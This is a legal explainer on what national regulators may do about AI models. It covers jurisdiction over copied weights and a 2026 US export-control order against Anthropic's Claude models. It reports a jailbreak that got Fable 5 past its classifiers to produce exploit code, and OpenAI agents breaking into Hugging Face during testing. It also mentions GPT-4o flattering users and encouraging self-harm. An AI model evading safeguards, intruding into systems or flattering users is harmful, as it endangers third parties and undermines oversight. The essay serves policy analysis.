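# What national regulators may lawfully do about AI models: distribution, actors and transactions within their reach

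## What does it mean for a government to have authority over an AI model?

When a government regulates AI models, it uses its legal powers over the companies and people who build, distribute and run them. Most of these powers existed before AI, including the powers to license exports, order unsafe goods off the market, fine companies and seize property. Officials who want to act on a model usually start with one of these. They are most effective within the government's own territory, where it can send inspectors to a company's office. To inspect an office in another country, it needs that country's consent. The same limit applies to the European Union, which makes and applies much of this law on behalf of its member states.

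AI models fit badly into this arrangement because a model is a file that is easy to copy. One model may exist at once on its developer's servers, on a public download site and on private computers in dozens of countries. Authority over "the model" therefore means authority over particular copies, the people who hold them and what those people do with them.

### Weights and copies

A modern AI model consists of an architecture, which is the plan of the calculation, and weights, which are the numbers that training has adjusted until the calculation gives useful answers. A large model has billions of weights. Anyone who has both the architecture and the weights, and a powerful enough computer, can run the model without asking the developer.

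The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 experts, ranks the ways developers release AI models from closed to open. The most closed models can be used only inside the company. The public can use others only through an app, such as the image generator Midjourney, or through a programming interface to which other software sends requests, as with Anthropic's Claude. Developers such as Meta and the Chinese company DeepSeek have gone further and let anyone download the weights of their models. At the open end, a few developers also publish the training data and code.

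For a regulator, the important distinction on this scale is between access over the internet and download. Users of a hosted model send requests and get answers back while the weights stay on the provider's servers, whereas users of an open-weight model download the weights. Many open-weight models are not open source, though people often call them that. Meta's Llama models, for example, have restrictive licence terms and come without the training code. A developer can sue over a breach of the licence, but the licence does not stop the model from running.

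*A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026), a proposal for graded access to the most capable systems, lists what a provider can do while it hosts a model: monitor use, limit the rate of requests, investigate abuse, cut off a customer, improve the safeguards or withdraw the model. It points out that once someone has downloaded the weights, the developer can do none of this to that copy. The new holder can train it further for another purpose, remove the safety features, compress it to run on cheaper machines and pass the result on without the developer knowing.

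Two OpenAI releases show that a developer can reverse an update to a hosted model but cannot recall an open-weight model. In April 2025, OpenAI updated its hosted model GPT-4o, then restored the earlier version after outside evaluators found that the new one flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) compares this with OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, which people were downloading more than three million times a month from Hugging Face, the main public site for sharing models. OpenAI had no way to reverse that release. Hugging Face could take the page down, and the *International AI Safety Report* counts such removals as a real barrier to casual misusers, but a determined person can look for a copy posted elsewhere or saved on a disk.

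If a government orders the provider of a hosted model to change or withdraw it, and the provider obeys, the change reaches every user at once. The same order to the developer of an open-weight model binds the developer but leaves copies already downloaded unchanged. An order to a hosted model's provider can reach every user only while the weights stay secret, because it would not change a stolen copy. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* identified no confirmed public case of such a theft as of December 2025.

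A model can also be copied to another country more easily than a legal conclusion about it can be applied there. *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* (2025) gives an example from European privacy law. A developer who trained a model on the personal data of EU residents probably broke the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). Somebody else then adapts the finished model for a local purpose. The paper leaves open how a European regulator should treat this second person, who collected no data.

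### Making law, trying cases, compelling obedience

Lawyers call a state's authority its jurisdiction and divide it into three kinds. The standard American definitions are in the *Restatement (Fourth)*, a summary of US foreign relations law published in 2018 by the American Law Institute, a private body of judges, practitioners and scholars. *The Restatement and the Law of Jurisdiction* (Ryngaert, 2021) sets them out. Jurisdiction to prescribe is the authority to make law for persons, property or conduct. Jurisdiction to adjudicate is the authority to apply law to persons or things, mainly through courts and tribunals. Jurisdiction to enforce is the authority to use the state's power to compel compliance.

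Some lawyers treat adjudication as part of the powers to make and enforce law, as van Benthem, Kulesza and colleagues do in *Jurisdiction in Cyberspace* (2024), a joint work of European and Chinese experts. For AI models, it is more useful to keep the three powers separate, because a state can have one without another. Suppose a parliament forbids its citizens to release a certain kind of model anywhere in the world, and a citizen living abroad releases one. A court at home may be able to try the case and impose a fine, but the fine may go uncollected for years because the person and the money are in another country.

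A state needs no special justification for making law within its own borders. Its authority is harder to justify when some of the conduct, or the person responsible, is elsewhere. According to the United Nations' *Extraterritorial jurisdiction* (2014), a text that its International Law Commission prepared in 2006, claims of authority in such cases used to be exceptional but have become common as people travel more and companies operate in many countries. International law accepts several grounds for these claims, and four matter for AI models.

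Territory is the oldest basis for jurisdiction. It covers conduct that begins or ends in a country, even if the rest happens abroad. If an engineer in Lyon uploads weights to a server in Oregon, the act starts in France and ends in the United States, so both countries have a territorial claim. Van Benthem and colleagues observe that states now rely more on the place where an act ends, because a cloud company may spread one operation over servers in several countries and because anyone can pick a convenient country to start from.

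Nationality lets a state make rules for its own citizens and companies wherever they are. Few governments dispute this, but governments do dispute whether a state can also regulate foreign subsidiaries because its own nationals control them. Some states have tried to do so in data protection and related fields.

Jurisdiction based on effects is more contested. The 1987 *Restatement (Third) of Foreign Relations Law of the United States* accepts jurisdiction over conduct abroad that has, or is intended to have, a substantial effect within a state's territory. States developed the idea in competition and securities law. A price-fixing agreement made overseas, for example, can raise prices at home. Some scholars doubt that the idea holds outside economic regulation, and there is no settled threshold for how large an effect must be. Van Benthem and colleagues remark that one can argue that almost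 everything online affects almost everything else. Scholars often treat the GDPR as an example of effects jurisdiction, since it can bind a company that handles the data of people in the EU even if the company has no European office.

Protection of the state covers foreigners' conduct abroad that threatens vital interests such as national security. China relies on it in its Cybersecurity Law, which makes foreigners liable for serious attacks on critical information infrastructure. Its Data Security Law extends well beyond the vital interests of the traditional doctrine, covering data processing abroad that harms national security, the public interest or the lawful rights of Chinese citizens and organisations.

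(Two further grounds, injury to a state's nationals abroad and crimes of concern to all states, such as genocide, have had little to do with AI models so far.)

The *Restatement (Fourth)* bases all the grounds for jurisdiction on a "genuine connection" between the state and the thing it regulates. Ryngaert regrets that the *Restatement* does not define this connection further, and asks whether a payment that merely clears through a US bank account connects the payer to the United States. A handful of downloads from one country would raise much the same doubt about whether a foreign developer is connected to that country.

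### The *Lotus* rule

The law on enforcement is far stricter. The leading case began on 2 August 1926, when the French mail steamer *Lotus* collided on the high seas with a Turkish coal ship, the *Boz-Kourt*, which broke in two. Eight Turkish nationals died. The *Lotus* went on to Constantinople, where the authorities asked the French officer of the watch, Lieutenant Demons, to come ashore and give evidence, and then arrested him. A Turkish court sentenced him to eighty days in prison and a fine. France protested, and the two governments took the dispute to the Permanent Court of International Justice (the forerunner of the International Court of Justice), which gave judgment in 1927.

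France argued that Turkey had to point to a rule of international law that allowed the prosecution. The Court disagreed, holding that states have wide freedom to apply their laws in their own courts to events outside their territory, unless a rule forbids it. It found no such rule here, since the collision had taken effect on a Turkish ship, which the law treated like Turkish territory.

The Court applied the opposite default to exercising power abroad. A state may not exercise its power "in any form" in another state's territory unless custom or a treaty permits it. This rule also applied at sea, where a warship would have broken international law by sending an officer aboard a foreign vessel to take evidence after a collision. Turkey had not exercised its power abroad, because its police arrested Demons in Turkey.

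Few lawyers would still say, as the judgment did, that a state may legislate for the whole world unless international law prohibits it. States that extend their laws abroad now cite a legal basis, and other states object when the claim goes too far. The judgment's rule on enforcement still stands, as van Benthem and colleagues confirm. A state may enforce its law in another country only with that country's consent or under some specific authority in international law.

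The rule also covers remote access to computers. A teaching module from the United Nations Office on Drugs and Crime (UNODC) warns that breaking into a system in another country can violate that country's sovereignty, even when the purpose is to trace a cyberattack. Governments can consent in advance by treaty. Parties to the Budapest Convention on Cybercrime, for instance, may look at publicly available data wherever it is stored, and may obtain private data from abroad if the person with lawful authority over it agrees. The law is unsettled when an official gives an order at home to a company that controls data abroad. Such an order may itself count as enforcement abroad, and there is still too little state practice to show whether customary law is changing. The problem is most acute for orders with worldwide effect.

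### A power in statute

A basis for jurisdiction in international law settles only what a state may do in relation to other states, and gives no official the power to act. A regulator also needs a statute that authorises the measure and, if the conduct took place abroad, covers conduct there.

American courts presume that a federal statute does not apply abroad. The modern form of this presumption dates from the U.S. Supreme Court's *Morrison et al. v. National Australia Bank Ltd. et al* (2010). Investors had bought shares in Australia and alleged fraud, part of which had taken place in Florida. The Court found nothing in the American securities statute to show that Congress meant it to apply abroad. It then decided that the provision was chiefly about the share transaction, not the deceit, and dismissed the claim because the transaction was Australian. *RJR Nabisco and the Runaway Canon*,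 which traces how the presumption hardened, quotes the judgment: "When a statute gives no clear indication of an extraterritorial application, it has none." Another commentary, *Morrison v. Nat'l Australia Bank Ltd*, stresses that the result did not depend on whether international law might have allowed the United States to regulate the sale. Congress soon changed part of the result by letting the government and the securities regulator, but not private investors, sue over foreign transactions.

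Six years later, in *RJR Nabisco v. European Community*, the Supreme Court turned the approach into a procedure that federal courts still follow, as the Transnational Litigation Blog's *Throwback Thursday* (2026) recounts. A court first asks whether the statute clearly indicates that it applies abroad. If so, the statute reaches as far as Congress provided. If not, the court identifies the "focus" of the provision and asks whether the conduct relevant to that focus took place in the United States. The case concerned an alleged scheme to launder drug money through cigarette sales. The Court held that the racketeering statute's criminal provisions could apply to some foreign conduct, because they drew on other offences that plainly applied abroad, but that the right to sue for damages under the same statute required an injury inside the United States.

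A 2023 trademark case, *Abitron v. Hetronic*, narrowed the second step. The defendants had put disputed marks on goods abroad, and some of the goods later came into the United States. A majority of five justices held that some of the infringing conduct had to occur in the United States. The other four thought it enough that American consumers might be confused.

That reasoning would matter a great deal for open weights. Suppose Congress required a safety test before anyone "releases" a powerful model and wrote nothing about releases abroad. A foreign developer uploads untested weights to a server in its own country, and Americans download them. The harm may occur in the United States, but the developer acted entirely abroad, so after *Abitron* a court could well hold that the statute does not apply. If Congress had instead regulated running or supplying an untested model in the United States,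 the relevant conduct would be domestic and the presumption would not block the statute.

A statute can also go further than international law allows. American courts try to read statutes consistently with international law, but when the text makes that impossible, they apply the statute as domestic law, and the United States is responsible to other countries for the breach. Whether international law permits a government to act is therefore a separate question from whether a statute empowers it to.

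### Four tests for any measure

Two of the four tests for any action a government might take about a model follow from this. They are whether the action has a ground in international law and whether a statute gives the government the power to take it. The other two are whether a constitutional right prevents the action and whether a person or thing is within the government's reach.

A measure can be unconstitutional even if international law permits it and a statute clearly authorizes it. In the United States, the main possible obstacle is freedom of speech, because releasing weights means publishing information. Other constitutions protect property, privacy in the home or the freedom to run a business, and each of these protections could apply to an order to hand over or delete a file.

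Whether a government can reach someone depends more on facts than on law. It can act against someone who lives in the country, keeps money there, has an office or servers there, or needs something that only a local business supplies. Turkey could imprison Demons, the French officer in the Lotus case, because he had come ashore. If a developer has no such tie, officials may be able to compel a company that does have one and that stores or carries the model.

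The consequences of failing each test differ. If a measure has no basis in international law, the government faces protests from other states, though its own courts may still uphold it. If no statute authorizes the measure or a constitutional right forbids it, a domestic court can annul it. If the measure fails only because its targets are beyond the government's reach, it remains valid but the government cannot enforce it.

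### One model and five copies

Suppose a company in country A developed an open-weight model called Heron and keeps the original weights there. The company uploaded a copy to a download site that a firm in country B runs on servers in B. In country C, a business downloaded Heron from that site and uses it to serve customers, and a private user downloaded it from the same site and runs it at home. Someone in country D then took a copy from B and put it on a mirror site, a second public source for the same file. Each holder is a national of the country where their copy is.

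The table gives each country's grounds for making rules about a copy, its holder, or the transfer that produced it.

| Copy | Country A | Country B | Country C | Country D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's original, in A | Territory, nationality | Territory, for the upload that ended in B | Effects of the release in C | Effects of the release in D |
| Download site's copy, in B | Territory and nationality, for the developer's upload; otherwise effects or protection | Territory, nationality | Territory, for downloads that end in C; effects | Territory, for the download that ended in D; effects |
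| Business's copy, in C | Effects or protection, if its use harms A | Territory, for the transfer that began in B; otherwise effects or protection | Territory, nationality | Effects or protection, if its use harms D |
| Private user's copy, in C | Effects or protection, if its use harms A | Territory, for the transfer that began in B; otherwise effects or protection | Territory, nationality | Effects or protection, if its use harms D |
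| Mirror site's copy, in D | Effects or protection, if the mirror harms A | Territory, for the transfer that began in B; otherwise effects or protection | Territory, for downloads that end in C; effects | Territory, nationality |

Country A's authority is strongest at the moment of release, because the developer is its national and the upload began on its territory. This is why export controls on publication target that act. A has neither ground for authority over what the business in C does afterwards, so it would have to show a substantial effect at home or a threat to its vital interests. A private user in C who runs Heron on a home computer to sort recipes has no effect on A, B or D. If the same person used Heron to attack a power station in A, A could claim authority on the grounds of both effects and protection.

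The table would change if the holders had ties to other countries. Suppose the business in C ran its copy on machines rented from a cloud company from A. Country A could then make rules for the cloud company as its national, even though the data centre is in C. This arrangement is common. *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (Richardson, Yi and colleagues, 2025) examined 775 data-centre projects outside the United States and estimated that American companies operated 48 per cent of them by investment value. The figure is rough because it relies on public announcements and more than half the projects had no identifiable operator. Both the United States and China already have laws that require their companies to hand over data on request wherever they store it.

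Several countries can therefore have a good claim over the same copy, and customary international law doesn't rank their claims. Governments may hold back where another state's interest is greater, or agree on priorities by treaty, but neither A nor C is obliged to give way to the other over the cloud company. Richardson and colleagues note that a claim to jurisdiction differs from control, which depends on enforcement power, the company's cooperation and agreements between governments.

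None of these grounds lets one country's officials act inside another. Investigators in C who want to examine the mirror in D can probably download Heron from it like anyone else. The *Tallinn Manual 2.0*, a study of how international law applies to cyber operations, treats access to public data as an act at home even when the server is abroad. The investigators would need D's consent to break into the server and delete the file.

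## What can a government order a developer on its own territory to do?

A developer whose offices, engineers and bank accounts are all in one country cannot easily escape that country's officials. International law also allows the government to act, because it has jurisdiction over both its territory and its nationals. The usual uncertainty is whether a statute gives officials the power they want to use.

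The hardest test of that question so far came on 12 June 2026, when the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic, the San Francisco company behind the Claude models, to get a licence before giving any foreign person access to its two newest models. Within hours the company had switched both off for everybody, including Americans. The department relied on export control law, which Congress wrote mainly for goods and know-how that leave the country. Lawyers still disagree over whether that law covers the use of a model that stays on its developer's servers.

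### Eighteen days in June

Anthropic had released the two models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, on 9 June. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), they are the same underlying model with different safeguards. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and only a small group of trusted partners could use it, for defensive cybersecurity. Fable 5 was for the general public and came with classifiers, smaller AI systems that watch a conversation and block what look like requests for help with a cyberattack.

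Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, found a way past those safeguards (a "jailbreak"). They prompted Fable 5 in a way that got it to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit the flaw. Amazon's chief executive reportedly passed the findings to the Treasury Secretary (Rasser, *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, 2026).

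The two sides disagree about what happened next. David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, said the administration asked Anthropic to fix the weakness or withdraw the model, and that the company refused. A senior official accused the company of "recklessness" in Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*. Anthropic replied in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that the jailbreak was narrow and had turned up only minor flaws that were already known. It later reported that every model it tested could produce the same exploit code, including its own small Claude Haiku 4.5 and Kimi K2.7, from the Chinese company Moonshot. If so, the order took away an ability that people could still get from other models.

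In a letter to Anthropic, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick required an individual licence before either model went "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located", according to *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a Bloomberg report reprinted by NewsTimes. The requirement covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. Lutnick threatened civil and criminal penalties, and under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 a wilful violation can bring up to twenty years in prison.

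Export lawyers call this kind of notice an "is informed" letter because the Commerce Department uses it to inform one company that it now needs a licence. The requirement takes effect immediately, without a draft rule or public consultation. Such letters are fairly common in the chip trade, and the law firm HSF Kramer notes that Nvidia received some in 2025 about sales to China. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* says the typical letter covers only dealings with particular customers, and calls the breadth of this one unprecedented.

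Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for all customers, including foreign organisations that had been using Mythos 5 to find weaknesses in their own systems. The United States did not need jurisdiction over those organisations, because it could give its order to the company that served them.

Two weeks of talks followed. On 26 June Lutnick dropped the Mythos 5 licence requirement for a list of approved organisations, their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign staff. The controls on Fable 5 stayed in place. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that he kept the right to change the list "at any time". On 30 June the department lifted the controls on both models, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day.

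By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocked the Amazon technique in more than 99 per cent of cases, but also blocked more harmless coding requests. It had also promised the government earlier access to its most capable models, quick reports of serious jailbreaks, and staff and computing power for joint testing. Steptoe's *The Weekly Inference* treats these promises as the conditions of Fable's return. Commerce can attach conditions to an export licence, but here it removed the licence requirement, so the promises are not licence conditions. If Anthropic broke one, the obvious sanction would be another letter.

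### The two provisions in the letter

Lutnick cited one section of the Export Control Reform Act and one section of the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which the department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers under the Act.

The regulation, 15 C.F.R. 744.22 (BIS, *§ 744.22 Restrictions on exports, reexports, and transfers (in-country)*), covers "military-intelligence end users", meaning the intelligence branches of armed forces, in China, Russia, Belarus, Burma, Cambodia, Venezuela and a few countries under heavier embargo. Russia's GRU is one such user. Paragraph (a) forbids anyone to knowingly send these users any item subject to the EAR without a licence. Paragraph (b) lets BIS tell a particular company that it needs a licence for specific exports because of an "unacceptable risk" that the item will end up with such a user. BIS reviews applications with a presumption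 of denial, so a licence requirement under this section is close to a ban.

Lutnick did invoke that risk, according to the Reuters reporter Karen Freifeld, who saw a copy of the letter. The difficulty is that a rule about the spies of ten or so countries is much narrower than an order about every foreigner. The law firm Mayer Brown, in *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities gave Commerce some factual basis for its concern, but knows of no precedent for a worldwide requirement on this ground. A defender of the order could answer that online accounts are easy to share and that a Russian officer can sign up from Paris, so a control limited to Russia would achieve little. This is a serious argument about enforcement, but it would be stronger if the department had explained why a narrower control would not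 work.

The statutory provision, 50 U.S.C. 4817(b)(1), directs the Commerce Secretary to control "emerging and foundational technologies". The text reproduced by LegalFix expressly lets the Secretary impose a temporary control by telling a particular person to get a licence before exporting, which fits an "is informed" letter well. But the power covers only technology that the government has identified under subsection (a). According to CustomsMobile's *Requirements to identify and control the export of emerging and foundational technologies*, identification involves several departments, which must consider foreign development of the technology, the likely harm to American development and whether controls would work. The process must also include a public comment period. When setting the level of control, the Secretary must consider the countries already subject to restrictions and the technology's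 potential users.

Two Democratic and two Republican members of Congress wrote to Lutnick about this on 18 June (Rep. Liccardo's office, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026). They asked whether the department had gone through the process before treating the models as emerging technology, why it thought it could skip the process if it had not, and whether other models, including open-weight ones still in public use, had the same capability. The comment requirement matters more here than it might elsewhere because the Export Control Reform Act exempts export controls from most of the general law on how agencies make rules. Section 4817 contains its own comment requirement, which Commerce can't avoid by relying on that general exemption.

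### Is the model an "item"?

Export controls apply to items, which include commodities, software and technology. A model's weights fit this definition best, because whoever receives them can run the model without Anthropic. In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026), the law professor Alan Rozenshtein calls weights the cleanest fit for export control and finds the legal framework behind the order at least plausible on its face.

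In January 2025, the Biden administration's Commerce Department issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which put the weights of some advanced models on the control list. The Trump administration announced that May that it would rescind the rule. That did not necessarily leave Lutnick without authority over weights, because section 744.22 covers any item subject to the EAR, whether or not it is on the list.

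The letter, however, named the models and not their weights, which Mayer Brown believes no earlier control had done. A model in that broader sense would have to count as "technology". The Act defines technology as information necessary for the development, production or use of something else, and the regulations say "required" where the Act says "necessary". Lutnick did not identify the something else. (The word "models" does appear in the regulations' definition of technology, but it has been there since at least 1996, when it can hardly have meant this.)

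A control on the weights alone, rather than on the model itself, would not affect users of a hosted model, because they never receive the weights. It would mainly restrict foreign engineers inside Anthropic. Rozenshtein points out that these could include some of the people the company needed to repair the safeguards.

### Is remote use an "export"?

BIS's *§ 734.13 Export* describes the first kind of export as an "actual shipment or transmission out of the United States". Suppose a programmer in Paris asks Fable 5 to check some code. Her prompt travels to a data centre, where the model runs and sends back an answer. If the data centre is in the United States, only the answer leaves the country.

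Commerce had considered similar arrangements three times in its advisory opinions, which are written replies to companies unsure of the rules. The first, in January 2009, was about renting out computing power over a network. Commerce concluded that the service was outside the EAR because the provider sends the customer no commodity, software or technology. If the customer then transfers controlled data abroad, the customer is the exporter. The provider does not have to police those transfers, as DeButts (2014) explains in a summary of the opinions.

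The second opinion, in 2011, dealt with foreign technicians on a cloud company's staff. According to Burns (2013), Commerce reasoned that their work raised no problem because the cloud company was not an exporter. The third, in 2014, dealt with an online shop whose customers used software in the cloud without downloading it, much as people use a hosted model. Commerce confirmed its earlier view, though Morgan Lewis (2014) warned cloud companies that some of their common practices could still bring them under the rules.

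All three opinions were still on the bureau's website in June 2026, and a whole industry had relied on them. They are open to dispute, though, because an advisory opinion is not a regulation and Commerce can change its position. The facts also differ. In 2009 the customer rented a machine to do its own calculation, whereas Anthropic's own system composes the answer that Fable 5 sends to Paris. If that answer contained controlled technology, Anthropic would find it harder to say that somebody else had exported it.

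The 2009 opinion also allowed for a different power. The EAR directly restrict some services by Americans, even when nothing is exported, if the services assist with weapons of mass destruction or certain military-intelligence uses. For weapons, the bureau wrote, the restriction applies only if a cloud company knows that its service will directly assist the forbidden activity. A rule of this kind could stop Anthropic from knowingly serving the GRU, but it would not justify cutting off the programmer in Paris.

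The Remote Access Security Act, which the House of Representatives passed in January 2026, would close this gap by letting Commerce regulate foreigners' remote access to items subject to the EAR. It had not become law by the end of June. Rozenshtein and Mayer Brown both infer from the bill that Commerce lacks this power now, since the House would otherwise have had no reason to pass it. The inference has some force, but a court would be unlikely to base a judgment on it. One chamber's vote in 2026 is weak evidence of what Congress meant in 2018, and legislators sometimes pass a bill only to remove doubt.

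### Is a reply a "release"?

The second kind of export can happen without anything crossing a border. If a company in California releases controlled technology or source code to a foreign person there, the law treats the release as an export to that person's country of citizenship or permanent residence. Lawyers call this a deemed export. The rule makes most sense in a laboratory, where a visiting engineer can learn how to make something and take that knowledge home.

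The answer then depends on what "release" means. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* cites a 2016 rule in which the bureau explained the term. Under that rule, a foreign person must learn something about the underlying technology. A brief look at an object may not be enough, and the mere possibility of access does not count. Someone who chats with Fable 5 does not see its weights, architecture or code, and the essay says it would be "a considerable stretch" to call the exchange a release of the model.

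Commerce could reply that access to a model gradually transfers the technology through distillation. A rival can put a huge number of questions to a model and train its own model on the answers, so that the copy gains some of the original's ability. Anthropic has itself accused Chinese laboratories of doing this.

This reply conflicts with how the EAR already treat a similar case. Programmers write source code, which people can read, and a machine turns it into object code, which computers run and people mostly cannot read. An expert can reconstruct source code from object code with enough work, yet the definition of a deemed export covers source code "but not object code". By the same reasoning, a chat should not count as a release just because someone could, with enough work, distill the model from it. The comparison isn't perfect, since distillation can be automated and can yield a useful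 competitor without recovering the original. But it rests on the regulation's own text, and Commerce would have to explain why a prompt deserves stricter treatment than a copy of the program.

The same exclusion could complicate even the clear case of the weights because, like object code, they can be used by a computer but not read by a person. If a court classed them as object code, showing them to a foreign engineer in San Francisco would not be a deemed export, although sending them to Paris would still be an export of software. Most commentary on the June order assumes that weights are technology, but no court seems to have decided the question.

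Rozenshtein offers Commerce an alternative argument based on the model's answers rather than the model itself. An answer that explains how to build a controlled cyberweapon might itself be technology, because it is information needed to develop or use a controlled item, and Anthropic clearly releases that answer to whoever asked for it. This is the government's most promising argument, and it would fit the concern about hacking. But it supports a much narrower order, because most answers contain no such information. The letter required a licence for the models and did not mention particular answers or the items they would help to build.

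To justify banning all access because some answers are dangerous, Commerce would have to show that Anthropic's filters could not block those answers while allowing the rest. The parties disagreed about that factual question. Anthropic reported on 30 June that researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the Commerce Department's own AI testing body, had examined the old and new safeguards and found them extraordinarily strong.

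### Why Americans lost access too

The letter did not restrict sales within the United States to citizens or permanent residents. A sale by a company in California to a citizen in Ohio is not an export, and permanent residents are not "foreign persons" under the EAR. The letter's phrase "transfer (in-country)" does not change this, because in the regulations it means a change of user or use within a foreign country.

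The table applies the letter of 12 June to five people who might have used the models.

| Person | Licence required? | What Commerce would have to establish |
|---|---|---|
| Canadian engineer on a work visa in San Francisco who handles the weights for Anthropic | Yes | That weights are technology, so that access to them is a deemed export |
| Indian student on a visa in Boston who chats with Fable 5 | Yes | That a reply releases technology |
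| French programmer in Paris | Yes | That remote use sends an item out of the United States |
| American citizen living in Toronto | Yes, because the letter covered every destination | The same as for the programmer in Paris |
| American citizen in Ohio | No | Nothing, since there is no export |

The last person lost access because Anthropic could not tell the five apart. According to CADE's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order*, the directive did not order a general public shutdown. HSF Kramer noticed that Anthropic changed its privacy policy during the episode to allow it to collect data on citizenship and nationality. A company able to check both could obey a similar directive and keep serving the citizen in Ohio. To withdraw a dangerous model from Americans as well, the government would need a different law.

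### A lawsuit from a customer

Anthropic did not go to court. It had applied confidentially to sell shares to the public and wanted its products back quickly. HSF Kramer suggests that other companies in its position may also do better by negotiating. One of Anthropic's customers, Legion LegalTech, an American company with staff in Canada, sued in Washington on 23 June and asked the judge to annul the order (The Next Web, 2026). Legion said it had a contractual right to use Fable 5 and had built its own product on the model.

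Legion argued that the order "exceeds every source of statutory authority on which it could conceivably rest", including IEEPA, the emergency-powers statute, which has an exception for informational materials. It also invoked the major questions doctrine, under which courts expect Congress to speak clearly before an agency claims a power of great economic or political importance. Rasser notes that the doctrine was central to the Supreme Court's February decision striking down the administration's emergency tariffs. Legion concluded that if the executive branch wants to regulate AI, Congress should authorise it plainly. The government's natural answer is that export control is a matter of national security, where Congress has long given the executive wide discretion and judges tend to be cautious.

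Commerce lifted the controls a week after Legion sued. On 23 July, Rasser still called the law unsettled, and no court appears to have ruled on the order's legality since. Lifting the controls made a ruling less likely, because American courts do not normally decide a dispute once there is nothing left to annul. They make an exception when the defendant has stopped voluntarily and could easily start again. Lutnick's statement on 26 June that he might "reevaluate and adjust" the requirements would help Legion argue for that exception. Unless a court decides the question, the next company to get such a letter will have to obey it or risk prosecution, without a precedent on whether the letter is lawful.

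### Requests, and the government as a customer

By contrast, Executive Order 14409, which President Trump had signed on 2 June, ten days before the letter, set up a voluntary review. Developers may give the government access to their most advanced models for up to 30 days before release, so that officials can test them for hacking ability and other security risks. The order expressly creates no compulsory licence or permit.

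A developer might still hesitate to refuse a voluntary request. Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026) reports that in late June the government asked OpenAI to limit the release of its new model GPT-5.6, and that OpenAI at first gave it only to a small set of approved customers. No licence requirement applied to GPT-5.6. But Anthropic's models had been offline for two weeks by then, and HSF Kramer doubts that a review is truly voluntary when export controls may follow. Anthropic had let the government test Fable 5 before release, and a person close to the company told Reuters that officials had approved it, so taking part did not protect the company either.

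The federal government is also a large customer, and it can punish a developer by refusing to buy. Early in 2026 the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company objected to the use of Claude for mass surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. Anthropic brought two lawsuits, and the courts have disagreed. In August a federal judge called the Pentagon's measures "illegal and baseless" (ABC News, *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'*, 2026). In September a divided appeals court in Washington accepted the national security case for excluding Claude (Law360, *DC Circ. Denies Anthropic's Security Risk Suit Against DOD*), and Anthropic has asked it to reconsider. A designation like this can cost a developer a great deal of business with the military and its contractors, but it doesn't stop the company from offering the model to everyone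 else.

### State laws and state lawsuits

American states have no export powers, but they can regulate companies that do business in them. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and most of its duties fall on those with annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks, publish a report with each new frontier model, and notify the state of critical safety incidents, normally within 15 days. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a violation. New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, is similar but allows only 72 hours for reporting an incident.

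Neither statute lets an official approve or refuse a release. New York came closer with its legislature's first version, which would have forbidden a developer to deploy a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The final agreement with the governor dropped that ban in favour of rules more like California's. Both laws let the state punish a developer for hiding a risk or ignoring its own plan. A developer that publishes a weak plan, follows it and reports its accidents on time is therefore unlikely to be punished.

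Ordinary liability law may reach further, because a court can judge whether the developer's precautions were good enough. On 16 November 2026 California sued OpenAI over a July incident in which the company's agents broke into the model-sharing site Hugging Face during a cybersecurity test. The state calls the attack a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards (*California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards*, Los Angeles Times, November 2026). Foreseeable harm and inadequate care are the core of a negligence claim. The state's theory also doesn't depend on a release, sale or export, because the agents did the damage while OpenAI was still testing them.

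A court can award money, and California's law on unfair business practices allows the attorney general to ask for an injunction, which is an order to stop. In principle, a judge could therefore forbid a developer to repeat a dangerous kind of test or to offer a product without certain safeguards. But lawsuits are poorly suited to a government that wants a newly discovered flaw fixed within a day, because they take months or years, the state has to prove its case, and judges are used to ruling on harm that has already happened.

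### A power to block

No federal statute gives American officials a general power to stop a developer from training or releasing a model. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in June, two days before Lutnick's letter, that the government should be able to block a model that outside testers find to pose unacceptable risks, with protection against political favouritism. When the letter came, the company objected to how the government had used its power and repeated that officials should be able to block unsafe releases under a transparent process set by statute.

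Rasser has proposed more detailed rules, under which a new agency would have 72 hours to check a specific claim about a dangerous flaw and could then issue a temporary order. The order would lapse unless the agency published a written decision, validated by independent testers, within 30 days. The remedy would depend on the danger, so a narrow jailbreak might call for a repair and closer monitoring, while a grave threat could justify suspension. Courts could review the result. Under such a law, the government could have required Anthropic to fix Fable 5 for Americans and foreigners alike without having to describe a chat as an export, and it would have had to show its evidence.

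Amodei went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), which proposes that the government should be able to block risky training, and that a company should wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. A power over training would apply before there were any weights to copy, when everything the government needs to control is still in the developer's data centres. Congress has not enacted the plan. Sacks called it "regulatory capture", meaning that such rules would serve the large companies that ask for them.

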